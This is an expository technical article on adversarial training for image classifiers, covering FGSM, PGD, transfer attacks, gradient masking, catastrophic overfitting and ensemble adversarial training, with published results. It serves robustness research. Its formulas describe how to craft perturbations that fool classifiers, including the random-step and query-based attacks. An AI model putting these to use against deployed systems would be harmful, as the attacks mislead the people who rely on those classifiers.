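# Adversarial training with examples from ensembles, generators and repeated attack rounds

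## Adversarial examples and training on them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers construct inputs that make the model fail, label each with the correct answer, and add them to the training data. Most of what is known about the method comes from image classifiers, which take a picture and output one label from a fixed list, but researchers have more recently applied it to language models. The practical difficulty is producing enough of these inputs, because training needs a great many and an input that fools the model now may not fool it after a few more hours of training.

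### Adversarial examples, budgets and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong even though the right answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard for neural networks, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried. In one batch of assorted photographs, every altered image was labelled "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged to people. Random noise is much less effective. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, but it got none of the adversarial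 versions right, even though they looked far less distorted.

Attacks on learning systems go back further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on fooling an email spam filter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) now classes adversarial examples as "evasion attacks", which modify the inputs to a trained model, not its training data.

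An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They most often measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may move every pixel at once, each by at most ε up or down. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Auto-ART* (2026) still gives 8/255 as the standard benchmark. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the 2017 paper allowed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits stay readable because they are nearly black and white.

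The size of a change can also be measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary geometric length of the whole change, or the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. The models tested in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) include one trained for ℓ1, two trained for ℓ∞ and one trained for all three. A claim that a model is robust means little without the measure and the budget. For example, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 loses accuracy sharply just above 0.3.

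Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters, the values learned in training, and can compute with them directly. In a black-box attack, they lack the parameters and must either query the model or develop the attack on another model and hope it works on the target. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as the test of the worst case.

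### The min-max objective

A classifier trains by reducing a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the model with parameters $\theta$ gives input $x$ an answer far from the correct label $y$. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

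The inner maximum represents the attack. It is taken over every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that the attacker could add to the input, and it selects the one that raises the loss most. The label $y$ stays the same because the right answer has not changed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum represents training, which chooses parameters that make the average small. If the value were close to zero, almost no attack within the budget would work, including attacks not yet invented.

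The inner maximum is hard to compute because a neural network's loss, as a function of $\delta$, has many separate peaks. Following the gradient, which gives the local slope, leads to one of these peaks, but not provably the highest. Checking every perturbation is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and merely choosing "up by ε" or "down by ε" for each gives $2^{3072}$ candidates. Every practical method therefore uses the best perturbation an attack finds instead. The loss from that perturbation cannot exceed the true maximum, so training on it understates the worst case, and robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget) can only overstate the model's real resistance.

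To test how bad the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks in the loss that it reached were far apart but almost equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist. The result is decent evidence but not proof, because every run used the same kind of search.

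The outer minimum is easier to handle. Developers find a perturbation, hold it fixed, and update the parameters on the perturbed input as if it were an ordinary one. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

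### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the input, this step would solve the inner maximization exactly.

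For example, suppose a linear classifier has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and outputs the positive class when the weighted sum, or score, is above zero. It correctly classifies the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) as positive, with a score of 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6. With ε = 0.2, the attacker moves each input by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, to (0.3, 0.8, 0.2). This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, to −0.1, which flips the label. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

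With three inputs, the attacker needed a fairly large budget. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so small changes to many inputs can move it a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. FGSM with the same budget made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

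For a linear model the whole training problem simplifies too. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and an offset $b$, the worst-case logistic loss is exactly

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training then pushes each correct score past the attacker's reach, which in the example above means past 0.7. It can do so by raising the score or by shrinking the weights.

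Goodfellow and colleagues trained their neural networks with equal weight on clean and FGSM inputs in the loss, and kept recomputing the FGSM inputs against the current parameters. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so the gain came from choosing hard perturbations. The test was weak, though, because it used the same kind of attack as the training.

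### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM move with smaller steps and takes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within the budget. On the linear classifier, PGD reaches the same point as FGSM because the gradient's direction never changes. On a neural network, the gradient changes between steps, and later steps can correct for this.

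Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Counting the pass that updates the parameters, FGSM training takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, 7-step PGD about eight times as much, and 40-step PGD about forty-one times as much. Much of the interest in other sources of adversarial examples comes from wanting to avoid this extra computation.

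PGD training made the networks substantially, but not completely, robust. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Under white-box attack, its accuracy was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7-step PGD and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.3% under the hardest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered images failed under PGD training and gave every image the same label.

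The gap between clean and robust accuracy has not closed. *Auto-ART* names AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, among the standard tests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applies it to robust classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. One of the stronger models classifies 75.0% of clean images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Comparing these figures with those for CIFAR-10 does not measure progress, because the task and the budget both differ.

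### Transfer

An attack made on one model often works on another, which is called transfer. The source model is the one the attacker uses to compute the example. A second linear classifier has weights (1.8, −0.8, −0.3), which differ from the first classifier's even in the sign of the third weight. It gives the original input a score of 0.30 and the perturbed input from the first classifier a score of −0.16, so the attack succeeds without the attacker having used the second classifier. An attack computed on the second classifier itself would have reached −0.28. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones, though they can still be strong.

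Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different designs and between networks trained on separate halves of the data, though the rates varied a lot. Examples computed on an MNIST network with 200-unit layers fooled a network with 100-unit layers 20.3% of the time, while examples computed on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network called Inception v3. Its error rate was 69.6% on one-step examples computed on itself and 43.8% on examples computed on the related Inception v4.

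Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity. A perturbation works if it points roughly along the target's gradient, and models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar gradients. They tested this explanation by giving a deep network's adversarial examples to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, chosen for its non-linearity, agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. Linearity therefore probably explains much of transfer, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that it explains all of it.

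Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy, but only 64.2% against examples from a second adversarially trained copy. A defence can therefore look much stronger or weaker depending on which network the tester used to generate the attacks.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also sets two objectives against each other, but its purpose is to produce realistic new data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks together in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between updating $D$ to increase $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1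 - D(G(z)))]$ and updating $G$ to decrease it. In the ideal case, the generated samples end up with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and $D$ outputs one half for every sample. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this result, because the classical conditions for convergence fail for them (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

GAN researchers also call their procedure "adversarial training". Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, combined the two ideas by putting an image classifier in the discriminator's place and training the generator to output perturbations that make the classifier fail. The generator replaces the inner maximization step.

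### Three choices

Methods of adversarial training differ in which model the examples are computed on, what produces them, and how often they are renewed.

| Method | Computed on | Produced by | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | The model in training | Numerical optimiser | Part of a stored pool at a time |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | The model in training | FGSM | Continually, as the parameters change |
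| Mądry and colleagues | The model in training | PGD | Each time an image comes up |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Other, fixed models as well as the one in training | Gradient attacks | Attacks from the fixed models do not adapt to the model in training |
| Wang and Yu | The model in training | Generator network | As the generator trains alongside the classifier |

Generating new adversarial examples frequently keeps them hard for the current model, but each new batch takes more computation. Once trained, a generator needs only a single pass per example, though it may miss attacks that a fresh search would find. When the examples come from the model being trained, their strength depends on its parameters. Training can then lower the loss by weakening the attack (gradient masking), even though the model still has adversarial examples.

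## Why a model trained on its own one-step attacks learns to mislead them

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, scaled adversarial training from small images to ImageNet. They tried multi-step attacks, but these took a lot of computation and brought no gain, so they trained an Inception v3 network on one-step attacks computed on the network itself. The network resisted those attacks very well, but much of that resistance later turned out to be gradient masking.

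### The ImageNet network

Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The sign is negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss for this wrong label. In each batch of 32 images, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 with adversarial examples computed from the model's current parameters. They drew a new ε for every image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained with a fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size.

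At ε = 16, the one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 78.4% to 29.5%. The adversarially trained network had 77.6% accuracy on clean images and 73.9% under attack. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same attack in small steps, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.7%. They still thought the defence useful against black-box attackers, because they had found that multi-step attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks.

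Networks trained and tested on ordinary FGSM, which uses the correct label, classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. A single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can infer the label from the change. They recommended attacks that do not use the true label, which eliminated the effect in their experiments. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels. It suggests this may happen because, on a network trained this way, moving in the one-step direction can lower the loss, making the image easier to classify.

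### Two solutions to one objective

Tramèr and colleagues explained why this happens. One-step training replaces the inner maximum with whatever point FGSM reaches, so it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\, x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y)\big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice. They determine the loss at the attacked image, and they also determine the gradient, and hence where the attack lands. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring this average close to zero in two very different ways:

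$$L(x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
L(x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta).$$

A network can achieve low loss on its own one-step attacks in two ways. It can have no adversarial examples within the budget, or it can have them but with a loss surface that bends so sharply near the image that the slope there is a poor guide to where they are. The training objective does not distinguish between the two. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum and liken it to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

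Suppose an image has a single pixel, which an attack can change by at most 1. The loss is 0.05 at the original image and rises slowly to 0.1 at +1. In the other direction, it falls slightly until the change reaches −0.1, then rises steeply to 3 at −1. FGSM uses the slope at the original image, so it changes the pixel by +1 and reaches a loss of 0.1. Because this loss is small, training on the example corrects almost nothing, even though a change of −1 is also within the budget and gives a loss of 3.

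Tramèr and colleagues checked whether the network from Kurakin's team had ended up in this state. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss reached by the one-step attack with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. They describe the one-step attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum on a standard Inception v3 and give 7% for the trained network. These figures must be the share of the best loss that the attack reached, because they treat the drop to 7% as a deterioration, even though "within" suggests that 7% is closer. The true shares could be lower, because an iterative attack may miss the real maximum.

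The direction of the attack had also become less useful. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface does not explain the drop.

As a more practical check, Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained network with transferred attacks. They measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice of label is wrong. The error rate was 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the network's own one-step attack. It rose to 36.3% under an attack computed on Inception v4, although transferred attacks are usually weaker. Kurakin's team had therefore overestimated robustness to black-box attackers, who could do more damage by running the same one-step method on an undefended network.

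One-step examples computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the standard Inception v3. This suggests that training made one-step attacks on the network produce weaker perturbations, rather than only teaching it to resist strong ones.

### A random step before the gradient

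If the misleading slope is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad
x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

The first step moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$ at random. The second uses the rest of the budget for an ordinary FGSM step from the new position. In the one-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the random steps land at −0.5, where the slope correctly points left, and the attack then reaches the loss of 3. The two steps together still need only one gradient computation.

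For ImageNet they used the least-likely-class version with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ and ε = 16/256. The top-1 error rates were as follows.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
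| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat an attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. But on an Inception ResNet v2 trained the same way, the random step raised error from 21.4% to 37.5%, while two gradient steps raised it to 41.6%. The random step helped against the standard networks too, which suggests that some bending near the data is normal and that one-step training makes it much worse.

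Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST model on the randomised attack, R+FGSM. It got more than 90% accuracy against R+FGSM, but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Their main remedy was to take some of the attacks from other, fixed models, whose gradients the training cannot alter.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that a different random start could make one-step training work. They drew the starting perturbation uniformly from the whole budget, took an FGSM step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the trained model reached 46.06% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Training without the random start gave 0.00%, and so did training with the random start and a step of 2ε.

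A network would become fairly robust over many epochs (passes through the training data), then lose all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two while its accuracy under FGSM kept rising. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network seems to reach the degenerate minimum abruptly. They could limit the loss of robustness by running five-step PGD on a single batch after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy dropped. For training without a random start, this preserved 38.86% accuracy against PGD.

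"Fast is better than free" suggests that plain FGSM training fails because its examples lack diversity. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network might learn to resist only those values. Limited diversity also seemed to explain the earlier failure of R+FGSM. In the paper's MNIST experiments, training with the Tramèr team's version of R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36.1 percentage points. Using a uniform random start raised the average to 72.9%, and adding a full-sized step raised it to 86.2%.

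Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the diversity explanation by training with 10-step PGD but forcing every pixel change to exactly −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the intermediate values were not needed. They argued instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation. FGSM relies on a linear approximation whose error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so it is more accurate over short distances. With the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended, the average length matches that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When trained with early stopping, plain FGSM with that step and no random start reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

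If that is right, a random start should only postpone the collapse, and they found that it did. It raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

To follow the collapse, they measured gradient alignment, the average of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

over images and random perturbations $\eta$ within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the neighbourhood, which is what FGSM assumes. In one run, around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. PGD accuracy went from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

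Even small networks can collapse this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to a single filter. Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, losing much of the speed advantage of one-step attacks.

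### Newer accounts of the cause

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse. Their loss falls when the attack tries to raise it, the same reversal that the 2017 work on label leaking reported. The proposed remedy penalises the changes these examples undergo. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. On that view, the network responds to the mark left by the attack and neglects the informative features of the image, which is close to the original explanation of label leaking.

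Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not undo the damage. He retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout.

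He then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, though the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that the objective has two kinds of solution. Pan's measurement suggests that no loss barrier separates them, so ordinary training noise can move a network from one to the other. The 7.5% probably makes the path look flatter than it is, because Pan's protocol uses heavy label smoothing, which trains the network towards uncertain labels. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above roughly 1.5, while random guessing gives 2.3, so a change of 7.5% is a fair part of the usable range.

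To counter this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. On one seed, this threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later and led to only 7.9%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts as well. Pan therefore combines it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. However, the reset fired in only one of the latter four, and Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

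Starting from a pre-trained network also helps. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds that FGSM fine-tuning is very stable at ε = 8 and falls clearly behind PGD only at ε = 16. When only the final layer is trained, FGSM never collapses, plausibly because the fixed layers leave little room for training to curve the loss surface.

### How fast one-step training is now

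In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks, schedules and data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS (smoothed convergence) | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
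| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which usually comes from before a collapse. Several one-step methods also beat the 44.3% that PGD reached without weight averaging, but they use averaging themselves, so the last row is the fairer comparison.

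One-step training's speed advantage over PGD has barely changed since 2020. With the same engineering shortcuts, Wong and colleagues needed 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 17.5 minutes for seven-step PGD, a factor of 2.8. LIET is 2.7 times faster than PGD with weight averaging. The accuracy of one-step training has improved, from several points behind PGD in 2020 to within about half a point now. Pan's method, at 50.45%, closes nearly all of the remaining gap but takes 1.05 hours, against about 2 for PGD.

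Some methods are still unreliable. ELLE, which penalises non-linearity, averages 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so some of its runs probably collapsed. A version of the method that penalises abnormal examples averages 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. LIET is much steadier. On Tiny-ImageNet it reaches 19.9% in 40% of the time that PGD with weight averaging takes to reach 19.8%.

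## Training on attacks made with other models

One-step training fails because the network being trained can weaken the attacks computed on it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed most of their training attacks on other networks, which they had already trained and kept fixed. They called this ensemble adversarial training. The ensemble only supplies attacks, so the result is still a single classifier.

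### The procedure

The developer starts with a few ordinary classifiers for the same task and freezes their parameters. Each training batch then goes through three steps:

1. Choose a source model at random from the frozen classifiers and the network in training.
2. Replace half of the images with one-step attacks computed on that source, keeping the correct labels.
3. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

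With two frozen classifiers, attacks come from three sources. The network in training is the source for one batch in three, and attacks make up half of each batch, so about one training image in six is an attack on the current network. A third are attacks on the frozen classifiers, and half are clean. For the ImageNet network that Kurakin's team trained in 2016, half of all training images were attacks on the network itself.

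A frozen classifier can supply the attack that FGSM missed in the one-pixel example. There, FGSM followed the network's own slope to +1, where the loss was only 0.1. The frozen classifier has a different loss surface. If its loss at that image rises to the left, the attack lands at −1, where the network in training has a loss of 3, which the update can then reduce. The network cannot move that attack by changing its own parameters. The frozen classifier's slope will not lead to a high loss for every image, but attacks transfer between models often enough that it should for many.

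### What it costs

Because the classifiers are frozen, the developer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set. A one-step attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, which takes one bit to store. For colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, that is about 34 kilobytes per image, or roughly 43 gigabytes per classifier for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The maximum perturbation size, ε, can still vary from image to image, since the sign does not depend on it.

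If the other models' gradients are stored, only batches whose attacks are computed on the current network need an extra pass. Assuming every pass takes the same compute, one-step training with half of each batch attacked averages 1.5 passes per image. The ensemble method averages about 1.17 with three sources, one of which is the current network, and seven-step PGD training takes eight.

Tramèr and colleagues kept all the models in memory instead of storing the gradients, so they had to halve the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. Their Inception v3 networks needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the 2016 network. Even at 1.17 passes per image, 280 epochs come to about 327 passes over the data, compared with about 281 for the earlier method, so using less computation per batch would not have reduced the total. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the slow convergence to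 the harder examples and the smaller batches, and storing the gradients would have removed the need for smaller batches. Their larger network, an Inception ResNet v2, needed only 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for ordinary training.

### The theorem and its condition

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness against attacks not used in training. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on some kinds of data and used on another, such as a classifier trained on daytime photographs and used at night. Here, the images attacked through each frozen source form their own kind of data, and a future attacker's images form another.

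Informally, the theorem says that a network which resists the training attacks will also have bounded error on a future attack, provided the future attack is not much stronger, on average, than the training ones. Leaving aside some detail, with high probability

$$R(h,\mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \operatorname{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*) + c_N .$$

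The left side is the expected loss of network $h$ under the future attack $\mathcal{A}^*$. The first term on the right is its measured loss on the training attacks, and $c_N$ collects terms that shrink towards zero as the number of training examples $N$ grows. The middle term is the discrepancy between the two kinds of attack. Any two networks of the chosen type agree on some fraction of images from a training attack and some fraction of images from the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of networks, averaged over the training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give a more intuitive version of the requirement, which is that networks should rank in a similar order of robustness under the training attacks and the future attack.

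This condition makes the guarantee much weaker than a defender would want. If a network errs on 10% of training attacks and the discrepancy is 0.3, the bound allows an error rate of up to 40% on the future attack. The discrepancy is probably much higher for large neural networks. Label leaking suggests that networks can recognise the traces an attack leaves in an image, so some pair of networks probably agrees on almost all examples from one attack and disagrees on almost all examples from another. In that case, the discrepancy is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

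The theorem also assumes that the future attack does not depend on the trained network, so its guarantee does not cover white-box attacks, which are computed from that network. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger formal guarantees out of reach for ImageNet and turned to experiments.

### Results on ImageNet

The first of three networks was an Inception v3 trained on attacks made with itself, a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen 50-layer ResNet v2. The second was the same, but with a frozen Inception ResNet v2 as a fourth source. The third was an Inception ResNet v2, with a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen Inception ResNet v2 as sources.

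For the black-box tests, they computed attacks on three networks that had not served as sources: an Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They also attacked all three at once. They ran five attacks on each of these four targets: FGSM, the least-likely-class version, that version with a random first step, a multi-step version of FGSM, and PGD. All 20 attacks used ε = 16/256 and 10,000 test images. The last column below gives the highest error under any of the 20 attacks.

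| Network | Training | Clean error | Error under its own one-step attack | Worst black-box error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Attacks on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Three sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Four sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
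| Inception ResNet v2 | Attacks on itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Three sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

These error rates include images that the networks get wrong without any attack, so subtracting the clean error shows the effect of the attack more directly. The worst black-box attack raised the error of Inception ResNet v2 by 24.8 percentage points after ordinary training, 14.7 points after training on attacks made with the network itself, and 6.8 points after ensemble training. Ensemble training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points for this network, and for the smaller Inception v3 by 1.6 points with three source models and 2.2 points with four.

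The method did little against white-box attackers. Multi-step attacks, and one-step attacks that begin with a random step, caused about the same error rates as on the 2016 network, which a multi-step attack had reduced to 1.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this weakness matters to a black-box defender only if such attacks transfer reliably, and in their tests the attacks did not.

That argument covers attackers who cannot query the model. If the model returns its confidence in each label, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the confidence changes. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker could then use the random-step attack, which already worked in the white-box setting, but they did not test such attackers.

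Plain FGSM, a one-step attack, was the most damaging transferred attack in their tests. Multi-step attacks transferred less well, and attacking all three held-out networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. The 20 attacks were a reasonable sample of the methods known in 2017, but because the one-step attacks transferred best, the defence in effect only had to withstand the kind of attack it had trained on.

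### Separation matters more than variety

Ensemble training makes most of the attacks independent of the network being trained, and it makes the attacks more varied. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this independence accounts for most of the benefit.

Their main evidence comes from adding the fourth source, which made the attacks more varied but reduced the worst black-box error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. With 10,000 test images, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the improvement may be noise. The error under the network's own one-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues blamed this rise on a drop in the share of training images that were attacks on the current network, from one in six to one in eight.

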